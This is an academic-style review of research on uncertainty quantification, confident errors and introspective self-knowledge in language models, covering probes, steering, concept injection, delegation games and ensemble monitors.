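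Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that most uncertainty methods fail on confident errors because they measure how tightly a model's outputs group together, which is separate from whether the outputs are true. They compare these methods to clustering algorithms, which sort items into groups by similarity, without labels to say what the groups should be. A clustering algorithm can measure how tight the groups are, but not whether they correspond to anything real.

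The argument is strongest for methods that compare samples. Semantic entropy explicitly sorts answers into clusters. EigV does so implicitly. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ come from the normalized Laplacian of the similarity graph, a matrix that describes how the answers connect:

$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

Each group of answers with no links to other groups contributes an eigenvalue of zero and so adds 1 to the sum. Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, uses the same eigenvalues to estimate the number of groups. Neither score depends on which answers are right.

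Consistency carries information about correctness to the extent that a model's consistent answers tend to be right, and on typical question sets it carries a lot. The abstract's claim that such methods are "fundamentally blind to factual reality" therefore does not follow. Chen and colleagues accept that the methods get high AUROCs but reply that easy cases dominate the averages. Tan and colleagues' figures support that reply, but also show that the easy cases can make up most of the errors.

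The case is weaker for P(True), which doesn't need several samples. Chen and colleagues say that it clusters the model's internal states instead. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the states of Qwen2.5 32B, in which answers with high and low P(True) lie in separate regions. But the model computes P(True) from its internal states, so we would expect this separation even if P(True) detected truth perfectly. The plot therefore can't show that the model "is not judging factual correctness", and the AUROC of 0.66 on confident errors is evidence that P(True) contains some information beyond consistency.

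Chen and colleagues exempt three kinds of method from the argument: token-level entropy and perplexity, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels. They don't claim that all three work well, and they say token-level scores do poorly on free text. Exempt methods can also fail on confident errors, where token probability had an AUROC of only 0.56.

They also compared which questions different methods flag. Using Qwen2.5 32B on QASC, a set of science questions, they took the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30% of questions according to each method. The overlap here is the number of questions that both methods flag divided by the number that at least one flags. The last column, added for comparison, is the overlap expected from two random selections:

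| Share flagged | Semantic entropy and EigV | Semantic entropy and P(True) | EigV and P(True) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

When each method flags its top 10% of questions, semantic entropy and EigV share only about a quarter of them, so a reviewer who switched from one to the other would see mostly different questions. This is a problem for the clustering thesis, because semantic entropy and EigV are the two clearest cases of clustering, yet they agree with each other less than EigV agrees with P(True). If all three measured the same internal consistency, they ought to agree more. Ties could explain some of the disagreement. If the model answers most questions consistently, many have the same minimum entropy, and the choice of which ones fill up the top 30% is arbitrary.

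A Bayesian might object that a score reporting high confidence in a firmly held false belief is working correctly, because uncertainty is supposed to describe belief. Chen and colleagues answer that such a score is little use for safety, and that researchers already judge the methods against correct answers. Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different claims. The score may draw on the model's own state, but it doesn't track that error.

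As a better measure, Chen and colleagues propose the share of errors a monitor catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This suits a warning system that must interrupt only rarely, but it needs thousands of right answers, since 1,000 would allow no false alarms. It also doesn't isolate confident errors. Under this limit, the monitor flags only the most uncertain answers, so semantic entropy could score well by catching obvious guesses. They also suggest computing AUROC only on the answers with the lowest or highest uncertainty, and the low-uncertainty version is closer to what we need.

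### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Chen and colleagues see training on correctness labels as a solution. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from such training. They used ten open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the medical set MedMCQA and an arithmetic set of their own.

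Each model answered without written reasoning, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each option. The probability of the correct option is the model's accuracy on that question, equivalent to the success rate over many attempts. They computed output consistency from the same probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is not.

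Yax and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of each model, with a linear probe on its final activations, to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and options alone. They tested the copies on whole subjects left out of the training data, such as ophthalmology in the medical set and easy multiplication in the arithmetic set.

Before training, each model's stated confidence correlated with its accuracy at 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on the held-out subjects. The improvement appeared in every model and question set, but the first figure is based on a percentage the model wrote and the second on a number read from its activations. Fitting a probe to the unchanged model would have shown how much of the gain came from reading activations and how much from fine-tuning. The stated confidence may also have been unusually poor because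 the instruction-tuned models received plain text instead of their usual chat format.

The more interesting result is what the trained score follows. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5 9B on held-out subjects, with the probe at the end of the network and, in a separate training run, in the middle:

| Held-out questions | Probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
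| Medicine | End | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medicine | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | End | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For medicine, a plot of the trained confidence against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high for questions the model reliably gets right and lower where its answers vary between options. It rises again for many questions with near-zero accuracy, where the model reliably picks the same wrong option. Confidence never falls below 25%, the chance level for four options, even though accuracy is often lower, because the score does not indicate when the model prefers a wrong answer. Plotted against consistency, the same confidence values lie close to a straight line.

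A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still useful, but these figures don't show how much better it is than consistency itself, which anyone with access to the option probabilities can compute without training. The correlations of 0.81 and 0.94 are compatible with any correlation between raw consistency and accuracy from 0.56 to 0.96. A study of a trained monitor should therefore include raw consistency as a baseline.

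The pattern reverses for arithmetic. Yax and colleagues attribute this to similarity with the training data. Easy multiplication is close to the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a distinct subject. Probes trained on arithmetic did switch to following consistency when the researchers tested them on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions and five training sets, the score was closer to consistency the further a question was from its 100 nearest training questions (correlation 0.49). But distance and subject are confounded, since arithmetic questions resemble each other much more than medical ones do, so some of the effect may come from arithmetic itself.

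A general sense of how well the model multiplies is also not enough to explain a correlation of 0.99 within one category. The success rate might depend on features such as the number of digits, which the probe could learn. Fine-tuning on 108,000 arithmetic questions might also have taught the copy enough multiplication to recognise the original model's mistakes. The score would then come from new knowledge rather than self-assessment.

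The order in which the probe learned to track consistency and accuracy supports the distinction between them. Its correlation with consistency peaked early in training. Later, on science and medicine, it predicted accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out subjects, so it had probably memorised which questions the model gets wrong. The probe also tracked consistency when it read from the middle of the network, so it wasn't just copying the option probabilities from the final layer.

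The results may not carry over to large models, written answers or models that reason before answering. The probe's input also doesn't include a chosen answer, so its task is harder than that of the probes in the study by Tan and colleagues. Even so, the results are good evidence that a score trained to predict accuracy will not necessarily do so on new subjects.

### Tasks where the right uncertainty is known

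For some tasks, the experimenter can work out in advance how sure a model should be. Random draws are the simplest example. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, and each answered heads in all ten attempts. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but GPT-4.1's output had an entropy of 0.0002 bits, or 0.008 bits when the prompt specified a fair coin. When asked to roll a six-sided die, both models always answered 4.

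Random draws separate uncertainty about an outcome from lack of knowledge. But the study used only ten scenarios and five samples per prompt, and it tests whether a model can act as a random number generator. A model that always writes "heads" may still know that the odds are even. To test monitoring better, researchers could tell the model that someone has flipped a coin out of sight, ask it to guess the result, and check whether its stated confidence is 50%.

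ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, come closer to that test. Their 200 multiple-choice questions include 50 that they call unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. With four options, a guess should be right 25% of the time. The stronger of the 15 models they tested often stated a confidence of 25% on these questions, yet they were right far more often than that. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 28%.

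The uncertainty was therefore not quite what the designers had intended. Some colours are more common for kiosks than others, and a kiosk may look the same for years, so a model could make an educated guess. Guessing well can also worsen its score. A model that always reports 25% confidence but is right half the time has an expected Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.19 of a model that reports the same confidence and guesses blindly. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the correct option at random, for example by inventing a kiosk and drawing its colour by lot.

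Questions about events after the training cut-off work better when the events changed a fact the model had learned. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) gives the example of Qwen2.5 7B naming Joe Biden as president of the United States, which was right when its training data ended. Such questions would test whether a monitor allows for facts that go out of date. They wouldn't test ordinary ignorance, because the model did learn an answer.

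Invented entities test ignorance more directly, since no training text can contain the answer. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related design with trap questions that contain errors. The model's uncertainty score should be high if it accepts the error and low if it rejects the question or points out the error. A model can still answer consistently about an invented entity if the name suggests an answer. Asked for the target of an invented drug ending in "-rasib", it might name KRAS every time because real drugs with that ending target the RAS family of proteins. Experimenters should therefore include both names that suggest an answer and names that don't.

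Removing information from a real question makes it unanswerable without changing its subject. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one version has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 methods on five models and scored how well each method chose which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

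Semantic entropy scored 0.59 and stated confidence 0.61 on questions with a single answer. Every method did worse in the other two conditions. On questions with several valid answers, these two scores fell to 0.43 and 0.26. When the researchers mixed the single-answer questions with the incomplete ones, the scores were 0.44 and 0.42.

In the version with several valid answers, semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is right, which is the opposite problem to confident errors. One question asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that names each half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 for the split over sotorasib. For the incomplete questions, the researchers counted a request for clarification as right and any specific answer as wrong. This tests whether the monitor can detect a missing detail in the question rather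 than a gap in the model's knowledge.

Misleading context can make a model confidently wrong on questions it would otherwise get right. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets with supporting passages, and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the correct passage and the false passage. With the false passage, the models often answered a question wrong in all or nearly all of their attempts.

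Zhou and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but usually got wrong with a false one. A good monitor should detect the conflict between the passage and the model's earlier answers, but their measure of uncertainty stayed low or fell. That measure averages the most confident tokens in each answer, which could include words copied from the passage, so this result is weaker evidence than the repeated wrong answers. The researchers also trained probes that often outperformed P(True) and token probability, but they made that comparison on other question sets, without the rewritten passages. We don't know whether the probes would detect errors caused by a false passage.

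This design is good at isolating the cause of an error because only the passage changes. Experimenters should ask what is true and tell the model that the passage may be unreliable, because repeating a false claim is the right answer when a user asks what the passage says.

### Scoring confident errors and new subjects separately

An experimenter can use questions with ordinary answer keys to test whether an uncertainty score detects confident errors. They sample several answers to each question, keep only the questions on which all samples agree in meaning, and compute the score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. A score that measures only consistency should get about 0.5, because the wrong answers that remain are as consistent as the right ones. A reliably higher AUROC must come from other information.

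Studies should use one set of samples to select the questions and another to produce the score. Fifteen matching samples don't show that a model always gives the same answer, since an answer it gives 90% of the time will appear in all fifteen about one time in five. Studies should therefore state the number of samples and the level of randomness.

Confident errors can be rare. If a model is wrong on 10% of questions and 30% of those errors are consistent, 2,000 questions yield 60 confident errors. If the true AUROC is 0.75, an estimate based on those 60 errors has a margin of error of about ±0.07.

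Mistakes in the answer key distort the results more here than in an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and consistently, and makes 30 confident errors. If a random 2% of the answer key is wrong, about 16 of the 800 correct answers will be counted as confident errors, making up more than a third of the apparent total. People should check every apparent confident error against independent sources, which is practical because there are few of them.

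If any part of a monitor is tuned, the study should report confident and varying errors separately for familiar and new subjects, giving four results. Tuning includes training and choosing a threshold, a prompt or the layer for a probe. Confident errors on new subjects are the hardest test, because neither consistency nor memory of similar questions helps much there. Holding out a subject by name is not enough if closely related subjects remain in the tuning data, as with easy multiplication, so the study should also measure how similar the test questions are to the nearest tuning questions.

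## Experiments on whether the signal comes from the model itself

A score can predict a model's errors without containing any information about that model, because it may only separate hard questions from easy ones, which any observer could do. Such a score can be useful, but it is the same whichever model answers, so it will mislead when a model knows more about an obscure subject, or less about a common one, than models usually do.

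People know some things about themselves that observers have to work out. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows she is hungry without having to watch herself eat. Researchers have looked for privileged access in language models by comparing a model with outside predictors, by changing its internal state, and by having it play games that reward self-knowledge.

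### Outsiders who predict behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that many later studies respond to. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. A typical question gave a prompt and asked for the second character of the reply the first model would write, or whether its answer would be an even number. Both models then had to predict the first model's behaviour on six datasets that neither had trained on, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers got the correct answers by running the first model on the prompts.

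| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Testing in both directions matters because one model may be a better predictor in general, or easier to predict. If $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy of model $i$ in predicting model $j$, the average advantage of predicting oneself is

$$\frac{(A_{11}-A_{21}) + (A_{22}-A_{12})}{2}$$

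If a model is more accurate by the same number of percentage points whichever model it predicts, one term rises and the other falls equally, so its skill cancels out. The advantage here is about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more training didn't close the gap.

In a test more closely related to uncertainty, the researchers checked whether each model's predictions matched how often it would give each of several replies, although the training examples contained only its most likely reply. When the task was to continue a list of animals, training Llama on its own replies reduced its average error in these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on the other model's replies reduced the error only to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other tasks. A model that can predict how its replies would vary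 has some access to its own output consistency before it answers.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, though it had never trained on questions about the new behaviour. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, because the old training examples no longer described the model.

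The advantage was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, and models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. The advantage also disappeared on a task related to confidence, in which models predicted whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer. On that task, Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

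More importantly for self-monitoring, a model's ability to predict its answer is different from an ability to detect whether that answer is right. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing the reply internally and then extracting the property they were asked about. A model that is about to answer "KRAS G12D" could correctly predict the last letter of its reply and have no information that the reply is wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation, which is computation about the model's own processing, and accepts that self-simulation qualifies as privileged access.

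### Disputes over what counts as self-knowledge

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences between two models in training data or learning biases could make one better at predicting itself than the other is, without any introspection. Testing in both directions doesn't remove this problem, because each model's own habits might be easier for it to learn. The paper instead tests whether a model's answers to questions about grammar and likely next words match its own token probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, and it finds no evidence that they do. However, it studied models without special training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before such training.

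Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They imagine a researcher who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She can correctly report a fever, but under their definition this isn't introspection, because anyone else could read the same thermometer.

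Their experiment concerns a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own sentences than each other's, and accuracy was no better than chance in either case.

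The experiment shows convincingly that a model's self-report can come from visible text. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because the software applies the temperature setting when it draws a token, after the network has computed the probabilities, so the network has no direct internal record of the setting. The network does compute how strongly it favours one answer, so a model could fail this test and still have access to its confidence.

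More recent results are mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' predictions about themselves forecast a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). This suggests that the models were mostly describing language models in general. But the 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise that remains in a single model's answers. A fair comparison would average the same number of answers from the target model.

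*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations instead of predictions. Researchers gave one model an explanation of a second model's answer and had it predict the second model's other behaviour. The explanation came either from the second model or from a third that had given the same answer. The second model's own explanation helped more in every model family tested. Some of this benefit may come from reasoning that only the second model had seen, although the advantage also appeared for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first.

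### Outsiders who predict errors

To test self-monitoring, an outside model should try to predict the first model's errors. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether they and each other would answer MMLU questions correctly. When the predictors could see the answer given, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. An outside model that knows the right answer can spot a mistake without any insight into the model that made it.

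To reduce this advantage, they removed the answer and left only the question. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The accuracies provide little support for that conclusion, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would do equally well. Comparing AUROCs would show whether either model could tell which questions Llama would miss.

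The second part of the study gives better evidence that much of the predictable signal is public. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on marked answers from eight models and compared it with copies trained on one model's answers each. These are the AUROCs for predicting errors on MMLU:

| Model whose errors are predicted | Predictor trained on that model only | Predictor trained on eight models |
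|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |

If errors were mostly peculiar to each model, the other seven models' answers would add little. The shared predictor's AUROC was also 0.265 higher than that of Llama 3 70B's confidence in its own answers. That comparison is less informative about privileged access, because the predictor had learned from thousands of marked answers and Llama's confidence had not. A test against an outside predictor is fair only if both methods get the same questions, answers and training labels.

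Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, met this condition by training the same kind of probe on different models' activations. Each probe learned to predict whether one target model would answer correctly, using activations at the end of the question. These came from the target itself, another model of similar size, or an embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as numbers but does not answer questions. The study used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

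On the full question sets, probes on the target model's own activations had little or no advantage over the best outside probe. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's fairly well. They tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, probes on the target's own activations predicted its factual errors better in all nine combinations of model and question set, by about 5%. They still had no advantage in mathematics.

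The 5% gap arises partly because testing on disagreements puts the outside model at a disadvantage. Suppose its activations perfectly revealed whether it would be right, and its probe relied on this. The probe would predict the target correctly whenever the two models agreed and incorrectly whenever they disagreed, so its AUROC on the disagreements would be 0. This disadvantage exists only because activations carry information specific to each model, which supports the general conclusion. But the gap doesn't measure how much the target's own activations add. To measure that, researchers could train one probe on the outside model's activations and another on both models' activations together, and compare them on all the questions.

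The mathematics result is also limited because the probes read the activations before the model began working through the problem, so they could not pick up a signal that appears when a calculation goes wrong. In both subjects, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

A simple classifier is still worth including as an outside predictor because it takes almost no compute. It could use the question's length, its subject and how often the names in it appear in ordinary text. If a monitor cannot beat this classifier, there is no reason to look further inside the model. A monitor that does beat it should next be compared with the strongest outside model available, because any monitor would appear to have privileged access when compared with a weak one.

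### Strengthening and suppressing confidence

An intervention can show that a particular internal state affects the model's behaviour, which a comparison of predictors cannot. A Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), did this with activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs.

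They gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. For each question, they calculated the margin between the probability of the model's preferred answer and the probability of abstaining. From the questions Gemma answered correctly, they chose 25 with high margins and 25 with low margins. The steering vector $v$ was the difference between the two groups' average activations:

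$$v = \bar{r}_{\text{high}} - \bar{r}_{\text{low}}, \qquad \tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

Here $r$ is the original activation, $\tilde{r}$ the steered one and $\alpha$ the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more confident and a negative one less confident. The vector was built using only correct answers, so it could not simply encode the difference between right and wrong.

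On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest negative steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest positive steering lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something along this direction in the activations causes abstention.

It is harder to show that this something is confidence. The vector comes from prompts that offered the option to abstain, and the margin that defines it includes the probability of choosing that option. The vector may therefore encode a general tendency to decline, or even a tendency to print the number 5, which stood for abstaining. Steering along it would then change the abstention rate even if it did not change the model's assessment of its answer.

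Kumaran and colleagues address this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer. The supposed intermediate step is therefore almost the same as the decision, and the analysis doesn't show that a judgment about the answer came first.

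The accuracy figures also don't show whether steering changed Gemma's confidence or only its general tendency to decline. With the strongest negative steering, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and was right on 59.2% of those. With the strongest positive steering, it answered 93% and was right on 53.7%. If the answers it gave under negative steering stayed the same, the additional ones were right about 51% of the time. A greater general tendency to decline would produce a small difference like this. So would a uniform drop in confidence, because Gemma's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.62.

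The study also tested whether abstention depends on how hard a question looks. GPT-4o's token probabilities, measured before it had the option to abstain, affected later abstention about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or any measured feature of the question's wording. This makes it less likely that the model abstains simply because a question looks hard. However, the ten wording features captured only 23% of the variation in the numerical representation of the questions. Another model's confidence would have been a stronger control.

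In another condition, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention depended about equally on the threshold and on the model's earlier confidence. GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly ever abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. A model may therefore fail to abstain because of how it follows instructions, not because it lacks the signal.

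### Confidence or readiness to commit

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), separates confidence from the decision more carefully. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without being told that they would later have to choose between committing to the answer and replying "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well the confidence predicted that choice and how well it predicted correctness.

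Across eight combinations of four models and two question sets, stated confidence predicted the model's later choice to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher. For token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02. Kumaran points out that the larger gap could appear even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its stated confidence is low will make choices that closely match that confidence. He therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness at near chance.

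In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran also steered the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence, which changed later abstention. The direction came from activations recorded before the prompt about abstaining, which addresses part of the objection to the earlier experiment. A general willingness to stand by an answer would still explain the result, which is close to Kumaran's conclusion. The signal comes from the model and affects its behavior, but it is a weaker indicator of whether the answer is right than users probably assume.

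Several controls would help to isolate confidence:

- A random vector of the same size should have a much smaller effect. If it has a similar one, the steering is only disrupting the model.
- A vector built from refusals of requests that the model could easily answer would show how much of the effect is a general tendency to decline.
- The experimenter can change what low confidence calls for. If an unsure model has to place a smaller bet, or ask for a second opinion, steering towards low confidence should produce that action instead of a refusal.

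Researchers should also choose the layer and steering strength on separate questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when it steers the percentages that three smaller models state.

### Changing what the model knows

Experimenters can also alter what confidence is supposed to reflect, rather than altering confidence directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes such an experiment on preferences. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much one feature of an option should count against another, and later asked the models to report the weights. Because the weights were random, models could not guess them from common sense, and the reports of models without the fine-tuning were unrelated to them (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). After extra training in accurate self-report, the fine-tuned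 models' reports correlated with their weights at about 0.75 on new subjects. However, the fine-tuning might have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they then recalled without monitoring how they made each choice.

A similar design could test uncertainty. An experimenter could invent 1,000 facts about fictional drugs and teach the model a random half. Questions about the two halves would look alike, so no outsider could tell from the wording which ones the model will get wrong. If an uncertainty score were lower for the learned facts, it would have to depend on the model's state. The score might only reflect whether the drug's name was familiar, so the experimenter should also teach the model something else about each drug in the other half. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can run this test, including through a developer's fine-tuning service. The test covers ignorance but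 not confident errors, unless the experimenter also teaches the model some false answers and grades it against the invented facts.

### Concept injection

Steering can also test whether a model notices a change in its own activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations for a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference back into the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection.

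On the keep-or-withdraw measure described earlier, a hit rate of 20% with no false alarms gives an AUROC of 0.60. The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and its reports of an injection are fairly trustworthy. But it missed four injections out of five, even at settings chosen because they worked best.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from reading the name in its own reply. This excludes the explanation that Song and colleagues found for reports about temperature. The injection might still make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. It also makes the concept's name more likely to appear, so a model pushed into answering "yes" could name the right concept without having detected anything. Asking unrelated questions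 whose answer is "no" during the same injection would test for a bias toward "yes".

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several follow-up studies. *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) gives its conclusion in its title, meaning that models can detect a change without identifying what was injected. Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) report that models recognise random noise in their activations, which has no content to identify. These results make it more plausible that models can detect disturbances, but ordinary ignorance isn't a disturbance. A model that doesn't know the target of sotorasib is in a normal state, and these experiments don't show that it would report that state.

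Lindsey's other main experiment is closer to error detection. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that it had not. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to compare its output with some record of what it was going to write. Such a check could catch a slip, but it would miss a confident error, because the model's internal state favoured what it wrote.

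### Games that reward self-knowledge

A model's statements about itself may repeat what people write about language models. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025) therefore uses games in which a model shows self-knowledge by choosing well. In the delegation game, the model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy it can estimate from earlier results. The model should answer when its own chance of being right, $p$, is higher than the teammate's accuracy, $t$.

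Suppose a model knows half the answers, has a 20% chance of getting each of the others right, and has a teammate who is right 60% of the time. The model scores 60% if it answers everything, and the team also scores 60% if the model delegates everything or delegates at random. If the model delegates exactly the questions it doesn't know, the team scores 80%. Because the teammate's accuracy matches the model's overall accuracy, any gain comes from choosing the right questions to delegate, not from a general tendency to refuse, which is a problem in steering experiments.

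A model can still do well in the game by delegating questions that look hard, such as every question about an obscure drug, without consulting its own state. To control for this, an outside predictor, such as another model, can make the delegation choices for it. If the team scores, say, 72% either way, the result is evidence that the model makes good decisions, but not that it has privileged access to its own state.

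In the second-chance game, the model learns that its earlier answer was wrong but doesn't see what it was. To do better, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. The experimenter compares how often it changes its answer in the game with how often it does so when simply asked again. An outsider could often guess the earlier answer too, because many models make the same tempting mistake. A second model should therefore play the same round, to test whether the first model avoids its earlier answer more often than the second model avoids that same answer. Even a clear success would show only that the model knows what it would answer, as in the work of Binder and colleagues, and not that it can detect its own errors, because the game supplies the information that the answer was wrong.

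Ackerman concludes that recent leading models can use their own confidence and anticipate their own answers, but only to a limited extent that depends on the context. Liu and colleagues include this work among studies that suggest reflective behaviour in language models. Unless the experimenter adds an outsider, the games test whether a system acts on a signal better than they test where the signal comes from.

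### Access to the model, and tests on an ensemble

Most commercial models don't allow researchers to read or change their activations, which rules out probes and steering. The other designs are possible from outside, and each has a version that works for an ensemble:

| Design | Access needed | Version for an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Outside predictor using text | Questions, answers and scores | Predict errors in the ensemble's final answers with a model that isn't a member |
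| Probes on activations | Activations of every model compared | Compare a member's own activations with those of the other members |
| Steering or concept injection | Ability to change activations | Steer one member and measure its score, the pooled score and the final decision |
| Teaching random facts | Fine-tuning | Teach different facts to different members |
| Games | Questions and answers | Let the ensemble delegate as a unit, and let a non-member choose for comparison |

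Teaching different facts to different members is probably the most useful of these experiments for an ensemble, because the experimenter knows which members should be uncertain about each question. If only one of three members has learned an answer, it should report low uncertainty and the other two should report high uncertainty. The test can also show whether pooling the scores hides that member's low uncertainty.

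If the members are copies of one model, as in the ensemble that Courchaine and colleagues built, they share the same weights. Each copy should therefore predict another copy's errors as well as its own, unless the two have received different instructions or text, so the outside predictor has to be a different model. If the members are different models, researchers can have each one predict its own errors and every other member's, then compute the average advantage of predicting oneself, as in the table for Llama and GPT-4o. If the ensemble had a high AUROC but this advantage was near zero, the members would be judging the questions, or each other's answers, well enough to find errors, but there would be no sign that any of them was monitoring itself.

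## Whether several models detect more than one

If a model answers "KRAS G12D" every time it is asked for the target of sotorasib, sampling it again won't reveal the error, but a second model that answers "KRAS G12C" will show that at least one of them is wrong. This is the main reason to expect an ensemble of different models to detect errors that a single model misses. The method fails when the models make the same mistake, because their answers then agree.

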